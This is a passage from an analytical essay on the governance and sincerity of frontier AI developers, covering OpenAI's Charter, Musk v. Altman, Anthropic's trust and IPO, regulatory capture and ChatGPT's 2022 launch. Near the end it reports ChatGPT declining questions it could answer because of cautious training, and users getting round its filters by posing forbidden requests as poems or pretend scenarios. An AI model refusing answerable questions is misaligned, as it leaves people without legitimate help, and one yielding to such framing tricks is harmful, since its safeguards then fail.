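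That reading may be a little harsh, because the surviving sentence is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter. But in the Charter, that sentence was followed by a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI. A director who objects to a risky release has a stronger case if the mission mentions safety than if it mentions only benefits.

On 26 April 2026, Altman published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compared them with the Charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. The new text contains no promise to do so. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to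 solve serious problems before going further. This allows for a pause over problems in society as well as in the technology, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone or specify what would trigger a pause.

Altman did not repeal or mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact. It is therefore wrong to say that OpenAI formally withdrew the promise, and nearly as misleading to say that the promise still stands. In the same text, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain the status of the company's best-known safety promise.

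### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, argued in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. He sought $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control.

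On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding as the court's own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and the claim that Microsoft had helped in the breach failed as a result. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

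As Goldman noted, the jury did not rule on the merits, so it never decided whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust or whether the company had abandoned its mission. OpenAI won and owes Musk nothing, but neither the company nor Musk's supporters can claim that a court backed their view of whether it stayed true to its mission. Most legal analysts had thought Musk's case weak from the start.

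The suit was also a poor way to protect safety. Musk owned a competing AI company, so a victory would have hurt his rival. Even a ruling that the founders had promised to run a charity would not have settled whether OpenAI was testing its models properly. The decisions in dispute were also years old by the time the trial began. The trial's main contribution was sworn testimony from people such as McCauley and Murati.

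### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's founders began leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020, well before its board crisis. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they worried that OpenAI under Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely.

Critics within the AI safety movement find this hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, four of the seven founders co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which describe how predictably a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. One of them, Tom Brown, was also the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.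 He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, which would give it time to work on safety before others caught up.

Critics argue that this group created much of the race it later worried about. They doubt that others would have built such models soon anyway, because Google's leaders did not commit fully until ChatGPT frightened them. They also ask why anyone hoping for a head start would publish the method.

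The second objection is strong, but the first goes too far, since Nvidia and Google were both building large language models before GPT-3 came out. Rapid scaling at OpenAI probably brought the race forward, but any estimate of how much is a guess. It seems clear that the founders disagreed with OpenAI about who should be in charge of building powerful AI and how carefully they should do it. They did not think everyone should stop. That made the structure of their own company especially important.

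Anthropic, like OpenAI's commercial arm since 2025, is a public benefit corporation, as CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) notes. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. This gives them some legal protection if they turn down profit for the sake of safety, but doesn't oblige them to do so. Shareholders can sue if the directors ignore the balance, but the public that is supposed to benefit can't.

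The stronger safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose some of its directors, and the original plan was for that number to rise in stages to a majority. The trustees can't block a release themselves, but directors they chose could replace a chief executive who insisted on one.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has appointed some of the company's directors, but investors also have seats on the board, so they are less likely to feel blindsided by outsiders than under OpenAI's old arrangement. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Investors could therefore defeat the trust within the rules, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to reverse the board's firing of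 Sam Altman. There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling Anthropic's managers. It might have influenced decisions privately, or it might never have faced a serious conflict.

Company structures meant to protect safety mattered more after Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It was the first frontier developer to do so, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

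Some of the largest investors have little formal say. Alphabet and Amazon hold 32% and 34% of Anthropic's non-voting stock, worth roughly $149 billion and $159 billion at the offer price, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). That should make it harder for them to outvote the trust, but OpenAI's experience suggests they still have influence. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, yet its offer of jobs helped bring Altman back.

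Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning doesn't commit Anthropic to do anything. It might help the directors defend a costly delay, since shareholders had been told about the risks.

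Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. When Amodei chose not to release Claude in 2022, Anthropic was a small private company. If he delayed a model now, the share price could fall the same day. A 10% drop from the offer price would reduce the value of his own stake by about $2 billion.

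## Whether the early concern was sincere

Before ChatGPT, the frontier developers had few rules that would bind a chief executive regardless of intentions, so a lot depended on whether their leaders believed their own warnings. This question applies mainly to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because Microsoft and Meta had never claimed, as companies, to fear a catastrophe.

People who think the leaders were sincere point to their early warnings and to what they gave up. Doubters reply that the leaders built the technology anyway, and that frightening the public could win them customers and favorable laws.

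### They worried before they had a product

1. Leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI described AI as a possible cause of human extinction years before ChatGPT.
2. They had no chatbot to sell at the time, so they had little reason to fake the fear.
3. So they probably meant it.

The second premise is weaker. A laboratory without a product still has to attract staff and money, and fear of AI helped with both, as Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic suggest. Sam Altman sent his first emails about OpenAI to Elon Musk, whose backing he wanted and whose fear of AI was well known, so they were partly a sales pitch. In a single email, Greg Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and worried about everyone dying.

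However, this pitch is risky for a leader who doesn't believe it, because it fills the company with people who do. Dario Amodei and other researchers went to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out before they left to found Anthropic, according to three people interviewed by the New York Times and quoted by Willison. Amodei gave a milder account in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, attributing his departure to differences in "vision and approach" and doubts about how responsibly OpenAI was developing AI. On either account, employees who took safety seriously caused Altman a lot of trouble.

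The pitch also worked much better in some years than in others. Shane Legg recalled that many of the people he told about the dangers of AGI found the idea "completely bonkers", so it can't have helped much in recruiting them. By 2015 Musk was giving away millions of dollars for research on the subject, and a founder had more to gain by sounding worried. The early date of their concern is therefore better evidence of sincerity for Legg than for Altman. For OpenAI, the best evidence is the September 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever and Brockman confronted Musk about control, because they risked losing their main donor by sending it.

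### Some of their acts were costly

1. Some companies gave up money or a lead over their rivals and said they did it for safety.
2. A company whose leaders didn't believe in the danger would have been less likely to do so.
3. So these acts are evidence that the leaders believed in it.

This argument relies on the idea of a costly signal. *Signaling*, an entry on the website LessWrong, defines a signal as an act that is more likely, or less costly, for someone who is telling the truth than for someone who isn't. That difference matters more than the amount spent. If sincere and insincere companies would both spend a billion dollars on something, the spending doesn't help us tell them apart.

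#### Four kinds of costly signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in October 2023. They wanted to help policymakers judge the intentions of governments and companies. They defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. They distinguished four kinds:

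- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models. OpenAI's Charter is an example, though its conditions were so loose that OpenAI could hardly be caught breaking it.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as when a company pays for a large testing facility.
- Installment costs come due later, as with continuing checks on a system already in use.
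- Reducible costs come at the beginning, but the sender can earn them back. The report's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Spending on safety is weakest as evidence of sincerity when a company expects to earn the money back. That expectation can change over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was an expense with no obvious return in 2017, but it later helped OpenAI build a product.

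#### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

One of the report's case studies, on the release of large language models, contrasted the actions of two companies. OpenAI published a "system card", a document about the model's risks, with GPT-4 in March 2023, while Anthropic decided to hold back its chatbot, Claude.

The system card impressed researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks. According to the report, it was less effective as a wider signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it. That release had set off the kind of rush OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concludes more generally that not all signals are intentional.

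The report judged Anthropic more favorably. It classed the company's lost revenue as an installment cost and argued that by waiting, Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the passage about corner-cutting.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since a company gives up much less by writing a document than by holding back a product. OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 would be a closer match for Anthropic's delay of Claude, although OpenAI gave up less. Anthropic's delay also earned it a reputation that helped with recruiting, which made up for some of what it lost.

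Anthropic's leaders also did not explain the delay publicly until after ChatGPT came out. If their account is accurate, they were not acting for an audience in the summer of 2022, which makes the delay better evidence of what they believed.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises two further problems. A company can easily send a signal without doing the thing it stands for, and perverse incentives can change a signal's meaning over time. Once people admire companies for delaying a release, a company can win admiration by announcing a delay it needed anyway. Delays before ChatGPT are less suspect in this way than later ones, because fewer people were watching.

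#### Toner's seat on OpenAI's board

Toner was a director of OpenAI when she co-wrote a report that criticised the company and praised its rival. Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her because the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, according to a New York Times story relayed in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Toner defended the report as an academic policy paper.

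The quarrel contributed to the board's decision to dismiss Altman that November. He spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner, according to a single source in a New Yorker account summarised by The Decoder. When the directors compared what he had told them, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as wanting her gone. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

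Toner had a conflict of interest, but it is hard to say which way it would have biased her. A director normally has reason to protect her own company, and her criticism of OpenAI contributed to a fight that ended with her losing her board seat. Judging by his annoyance, Altman thought a reputation for safety could affect how a regulator treated OpenAI, which gives a company a selfish reason to want one.

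### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation can show how differently words and costly acts should affect an outsider's opinion. All the percentages in this one are made up.

Suppose an observer starts at even odds, thinking it as likely as not that a company's leaders are sincere. Each piece of evidence then changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if they are sincere ÷ chance of it if they are not)

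| Evidence (each row starts from even odds) | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | New odds | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive says that safety matters | 95% | 80% | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| The company holds back a finished product for months | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The same delay, at a company that is short of staff and computers | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
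| The company releases a finished product at once | 70% | 95% | 0.74 to 1 | 42% |

A chief executive's statement that safety matters barely changes the observer's mind, because nearly any chief executive would make it. It would take more than ten independent statements of this kind to provide as much evidence of sincerity as one costly delay. Repeated statements aren't independent, since a chief executive who has said once that safety matters will readily say it again.

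The delay is much stronger evidence of sincerity, but a shortage of staff and computers would weaken it considerably, because an insincere company with the same shortage might also have waited. Anthropic was small when it held Claude back, so the third row may fit its case better than the second.

The result also depends on the starting belief. The delay in the second row raises a 10% belief in the leaders' sincerity to 40%, and a 90% belief to 98%. Two reasonable people can therefore agree on what Anthropic did in 2022 and how strong that evidence is, but still disagree about whether its leaders were sincere.

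### People who believed this would not build it

1. Someone who thought a machine might kill everyone would not help to build it.
2. These leaders did help to build it.
3. So they didn't really think it might kill everyone.

A few people have acted as the first premise requires. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. He wrote on 8 September 2026 that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. His resignation was a costly individual act, though perhaps less costly than it sounds, since Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) put his time at Anthropic at four months at most.

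Altman's standard answer, which he gave Musk in 2015, is that others would build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it first. If that is true, fearing AI is consistent with building it.

Another answer is that the danger comes from later systems. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI down had not made much sense to him in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that he now considered the situation "totally different" and wanted developers to slow down when safety measures could not keep up. By this reasoning, someone could have built GPT-2 with a clear conscience while fearing much later models. But the developer decides when the dangerous stage has begun, and by then it may have investors who want it to continue.

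The argument that "others would build it anyway" is a problem because any developer can use it to justify building AI. OpenAI and Google can each say it about the other, and a developer in China can say it about both. Each company that starts building also makes the claim truer for the rest. OpenAI's founders started a second laboratory partly because they feared DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders then started a third.

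That is a strong objection to the companies' conduct but a weaker one to their sincerity, because people often sincerely believe bad arguments, especially ones that justify what they already want to do. Altman wanted to work on the most exciting technology of his time, and he may have completely believed his argument that he should.

The decision to build AI is still some evidence against sincerity, because people who are truly frightened of a technology are more likely than others to stay away from it. But the evidence isn't strong, since an ambitious person and a worried person who accepted Altman's argument would both have founded OpenAI. People who build something dangerous only because their rivals will should welcome any measure that would stop everyone at once, so a better test is whether the founders supported such measures. Altman publicly asked for regulation in 2015, while privately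 telling Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop AI.

### Talk of doom is advertising

1. To say that AI could end civilisation is to say that it is extremely powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay for powerful technology.
3. So companies talk about doom because it helps them sell.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the best-known version of this criticism. Their 2021 paper on the risks of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", had led to Gebru's departure from Google. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. The four answered in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, talk of imaginary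 digital minds distracted from harm that AI was already doing, and exaggerating the systems' abilities misled the public.

Their criticism supports the first premise, but it doesn't establish that the companies were lying. The letter they were answering asked AI laboratories to stop training their best models, which a laboratory would be unlikely to request as a form of advertising. They also blamed longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Axbom (2023) quotes them as "not surprised" to see such a letter from an institute that they associated with dreams of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. They were accusing the institute of believing something foolish, and insincere marketing wouldn't need an ideology to explain it.

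Hype can also grow without anyone planning it. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) traced the excitement over chatbots through company websites, the blogs and interviews of well-known technologists, and New York Times articles. He found that prominent people and a media frenzy together drove it. A founder's sincere warning can then sell a product simply because journalists like to report it.

If fear of AI were good for business generally, we would expect the whole industry to spread it. But Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the large AI developers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the safety fears of 2026 "made up", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears hysterical ten years earlier. The advertising argument therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that fear helps companies that sell themselves as the careful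 ones. That claim fits Anthropic best, and explains less about OpenAI in 2015, which had no customers to reassure.

Critics have also used failed predictions as evidence of hype. *Security expert*, a Washington Examiner article about a specialist who dismissed Anthropic's warnings about its own AI, discussed Amodei's warning that AI could halve the number of entry-level white-collar jobs. It cited a study that found companies investing in AI were hiring more people, but acknowledged that these were large companies that may already have been growing. If Amodei turns out to be wrong about jobs, that would make him a poor forecaster, but he could still have been sincere.

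### Talk of danger invites rules that shut out rivals

1. Fear of a catastrophe encourages governments to regulate AI.
2. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules, while start-ups and developers who give their models away often can't.
3. So the leading companies spread fear in order to get rid of competitors.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier.

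Altman asked Congress for regulation in May 2023 and immediately drew suspicion. The Economist published *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) the same month. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who had taught Altman at Stanford, said that some large technology companies didn't want to compete with free, open models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Ng wanted "thoughtful regulation" but thought a licensing system would crush innovation. Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post quoted by Futurism.

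Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, revived the charge on 13 September 2026. Amodei had just proposed that AI companies slow down together, let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and get government help to do this without breaking competition law. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez called this a cartel and compared the evaluators to credit rating agencies. American regulators gave three agencies official status in 1975, he wrote, and 25 years later there were still only three. The companies whose bonds they rated paid them, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

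The comparison is a good one. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, so it too pays its own evaluator. The magazine also objected to METR, a non-profit evaluator that says it takes no money from AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, pays for part of METR's work. The foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

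However, Gomez did not accuse anyone of inventing the danger. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that he did not play down the risks. His dispute was over who writes the rules, so his argument could be entirely right even if Amodei is sincerely worried.

The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei as both preacher and bootlegger. If so, his belief can be sincere, but his financial interest makes his support for regulation weaker evidence of it.

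#### What the companies asked for and what they resisted

If the leading companies used fear mainly to shut out rivals, we would expect them to have supported rules that are hard on small developers and opposed those that are hard on themselves. We would expect leaders who sincerely feared a catastrophe to have accepted some rules that hurt their own companies.

The companies have certainly asked for rules. Amodei recommended a system of testing and auditing to a Senate committee in 2023, and by July 2026 he wanted mandatory safety tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that lobbyists for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were by then among those pressing hardest for regulation, and that all three companies already had the lawyers and security teams to deal with it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September that the company would support bipartisan bills on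 catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). OpenAI reportedly backs the FRONTIER Act, which would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators, according to Infocom.

Their record on rules that were close to taking effect is less impressive. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. Anthropic objected to an early draft, obtained changes, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it.

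SB 1047 is a useful test of sincerity because its $100 million threshold would have spared most start-ups and affected mainly the largest companies. OpenAI's opposition is easier to explain if it wanted only rules that suited it than if it wanted strict regulation for its own sake. However, the company argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and a sincere person can oppose a badly written law. Anthropic's late and qualified support counts slightly in its favour. The European paper is weaker evidence about concern over catastrophic risk, because the high-risk rules were mostly about ordinary uses such as hiring and education.

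Some of the companies' positions don't fit the capture argument. A company intent on eliminating free competitors would ask governments to ban open models. Amodei did not ask for a ban in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), though he did want tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Both controls would hold back Chinese rivals. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for the exemption from competition law that Amodei had requested. Neither company's proposals persuaded everyone in government. Lawmakers and regulators questioned whether the exemption would strengthen the biggest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

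Townhall pointed out that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability, which would make a company pay for the harm its AI causes. An audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, while liability grows with the number of customers and the damage done. A leader who wanted to convince sceptics could ask for liability as well as audits.

The accusers have interests of their own. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Gomez runs a competitor. Having a motive doesn't make them or Amodei wrong.

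Capture also can't explain the earliest warnings. In early 2015 Altman had no AI company to protect, and strict rules would have made it harder to start one. DeepMind was a small start-up when Legg gave his interview in 2011. The capture argument explains why some companies asked for particular laws from 2023 onwards much better than it explains their founders' original worries.

### When motive matters

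Two AI companies could have behaved identically so far, running the same tests, publishing the same research and delaying the same products, even if only one company's leaders believe that AI could kill everyone. The other's leaders might think this is nonsense but have found that a reputation for safety attracts customers.

If two companies make equally safe products, one because it cares about safety and the other because safety is profitable, a customer has no reason today to prefer either. A regulator writing a law should also treat them the same, because a good law has to work on people who don't care. Motive matters when someone has to predict what the companies will do in a new situation. If safety stops being profitable, the second company will probably cut it, while the first may maintain it for a while at a loss. Motive also matters for decisions that outsiders can't observe, such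 as whether to report a worrying test result that nobody else has seen.

A sincere company can be more dangerous than a cynical one. If its leaders believe that a worse company will destroy the world, they may feel entitled to take risks to beat it. The leaders of the cynical company, by contrast, would drop a reckless project once it stopped making money.

Real companies are also harder to sort than these two, because they employ people with different motives, and some of those people, like Sutskever and Brockman in 2017, have mixed motives. When safety is also good for business, they can work together for years without finding out how much they disagree. They find out when safety starts to hurt the business, and the outcome then depends on who has the power to decide. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories, most of whom could not have slowed down their own employer,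 signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI down.

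## How ChatGPT was released and what safety work came first

OpenAI's founders had worried about AI since 2015, but few people at the company seem to have treated the release of ChatGPT as an important safety decision. Most of those who worked on it thought they were giving a friendlier interface to a model that customers already had. They tested ChatGPT, judged it slightly safer than OpenAI's earlier models, and released it free on a public website on 30 November 2022.

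### The decision

Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI shelved a chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, according to a February 2023 Forbes article that Willison (2025) quotes. They changed their minds in November, when those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity elsewhere. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored" of the chatbot. The quoted passage names no source for its account of the change of plan.

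In November 2023 The Atlantic gave another reason for the release. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders feared Anthropic would release a chatbot first, and Hao repeated this in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Hao's interviewer at Tech Policy Press, but it did not name its sources for this claim. Because Hao worked on both the article and the book, they are not independent accounts.

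The claim is still plausible, because Anthropic did have a finished chatbot that autumn, and fear of a rival would explain why OpenAI suddenly wanted to release something it had just shelved. If Hao and Warzel are right, rumours about Claude helped to start a race, even though Anthropic had kept Claude private to avoid starting one.

OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be so popular. Brockman told staff that the chatbot would get no more than "one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an employee quoted in the Atlantic passage that Willison (2023) copied. Within five days, Brockman announced that it had a million users. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety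 roles, didn't realise that ChatGPT had launched, according to the Atlantic passage.

Other safety staff were closely involved. Three months after the launch, four people who had worked on the chatbot described the preparations on the record to Will Douglas Heaven for MIT Technology Review. Their interviews are the best evidence of what OpenAI did before the launch.

### Testing and filtering

OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. It tuned the model with human feedback in almost the same way as InstructGPT, adding sample conversations to the earlier project's data. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the model learned to refuse many requests from this training (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). OpenAI also used a separate filter, its Moderation API, to block some kinds of unsafe content or warn users about them.

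OpenAI wrote in its launch post that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. OpenAI also had no reliable source of truth to train the model against, which made invented answers hard to eliminate.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that everybody at the company red-teamed the model by trying to break it. Outside groups did the same, and some trusted users had early access. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions with users for a few months and that its biggest worry was the model's tendency to make things up. Before launch, the team used what he called "our limited evaluations" to check that ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe than other models".

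Schulman judged ChatGPT by comparing it with models that people could already use. Agarwal said that the testers found unwanted outputs, but that GPT-3.5 produced all of them too. That standard made the release easy to justify, because if an existing model will already write a convincing scam email, another model that does it slightly less often adds little danger.

This reasoning compares the models but overlooks who would be using them. OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers and had never pitched them to the general public. Its researchers had warned in 2019 that an easy interface would help unskilled people misuse a language model. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard tests of ability, but that people found it "more accessible and usable". So the one change was greater ease of use, which the researchers had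 warned about in 2019 and which a test of the model's answers couldn't measure.

OpenAI staff called ChatGPT a "research preview" partly because they wanted feedback and partly, according to the scientist Liam Fedus, because they "didn't want to oversell it". The name also affected how they judged the risk. Agarwal said, "As a research preview, it felt fine." But the name did not limit the audience, since anyone could sign up. Altman warned on Twitter, as Curry reported, that ChatGPT was good enough at some things to give "a misleading impression of greatness", and that it would be a mistake to rely on it for anything important.

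OpenAI did a fair amount of work on present harms and ordinary product safety, as suited a minor release. None of the work the four described was aimed at catastrophic risk, which is reasonable for a model that customers had already used for months without disaster.

### What the board knew

Three people who were OpenAI directors in 2022 testified about the launch in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Altman and Brockman were also directors, so the dispute is over whether anyone told the other directors about the launch.

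Helen Toner said in a recorded deposition that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto, who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Toner wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Toner said this made her believe Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also reported her testimony that directors routinely heard nothing about major developments. She had told part of the story on a podcast in 2024.

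Tasha McCauley gave similar testimony, and her doubts about Altman's honesty went well beyond ChatGPT. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports concerns that included his failure to tell the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT.

Shivon Zilis, the third director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times reported. Mint's *Shivon Zilis testimony exposes hidden dynamics inside the OpenAI-Musk feud* placed this concern before the launch. If that is right, some directors knew about the release in advance, and Toner either missed the discussion or has forgotten it. But Zilis's words fit a complaint made after the launch at least as well, and in that case the three directors' accounts agree.

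None of them is a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after voting to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. All three said under oath that the board wasn't properly told, but the court never ruled on whether that was true.

The best defence of OpenAI's management comes from what Leike and Agarwal told Heaven in 2023, when nobody was accusing management of failing to inform the board. Leike said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. Agarwal said the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". A board doesn't normally expect a briefing on every new way of using an old product, and the launch would have looked minor if the most optimistic person in the office expected 100,000 users.

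This explains why Altman might not have thought to tell the directors, so his silence about ChatGPT isn't good evidence that he was hiding something. It is a weaker answer to Toner's broader complaint that she had come to expect silence. Telling the directors would have taken one email. They were supposed to be able to stop the chief executive on humanity's behalf, and they could hardly do that if they learned about the company's releases online.

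Knowing in advance might not have changed much, though. Toner also testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. She said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board became only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If directors had asked for proof that ChatGPT was safe, they would probably have got the same limited evaluations that satisfied Schulman.

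### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's launch post described ChatGPT as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". Iterative deployment is the doctrine that a developer learns more about safety by releasing a series of imperfect systems than by keeping them in the laboratory until they are perfect. OpenAI made part of the case for it in that post and more of it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* a few months later. The argument goes roughly like this:

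1. A developer can't predict every harm that a system will do once people are using it.
2. Releasing a fairly weak system reveals those harms while they are still small, so that the developer can fix them before building a stronger one.
3. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and several modest releases give it more time than one enormous one.
4. So releasing systems step by step is safer than withholding them.

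OpenAI was already calling its approach "iterative deployment" when it launched ChatGPT, before anyone knew how popular the chatbot would be. VentureBeat quoted the phrase that day, and OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it was applying lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, its model for writing computer code. The basic idea goes back at least to GPT-2 in 2019.

By 2022, however, OpenAI had become much less strict about its doctrine of releasing models gradually to learn from users. It had released GPT-2 in stages and put GPT-3 behind a waiting list, but it offered ChatGPT, a modest technical advance, to the whole public at once. The doctrine can't explain why OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn and then released it in November, since the case for learning from users was just as good in September. It gave OpenAI a respectable reason to launch, but the timing probably had more to do with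 competition and the failure of the other tools.

#### Could OpenAI have predicted the harms?

Curry reported that users got round ChatGPT's filters within days by asking for forbidden material as a poem or a pretend scenario. OpenAI's Agarwal told Heaven that these tricks, known as jailbreaks, weren't something the team had "completely missed", and Leike, also at OpenAI, said they knew before the release that jailbreaking was possible. By their account, a public release wasn't needed to reveal this harm. The team also knew about the bias and invented answers, which OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post.

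Users' behavior surprised OpenAI's staff. Schulman had underestimated how much users would probe the chatbot's politics, and thought OpenAI could have chosen some of its training data better. Above all, nobody foresaw how many people would use ChatGPT. The first premise is therefore true, but ChatGPT's best-known failures are poor evidence for it. Before release, OpenAI could have fixed more of the problems it already knew about.

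#### Did the release help OpenAI fix them?

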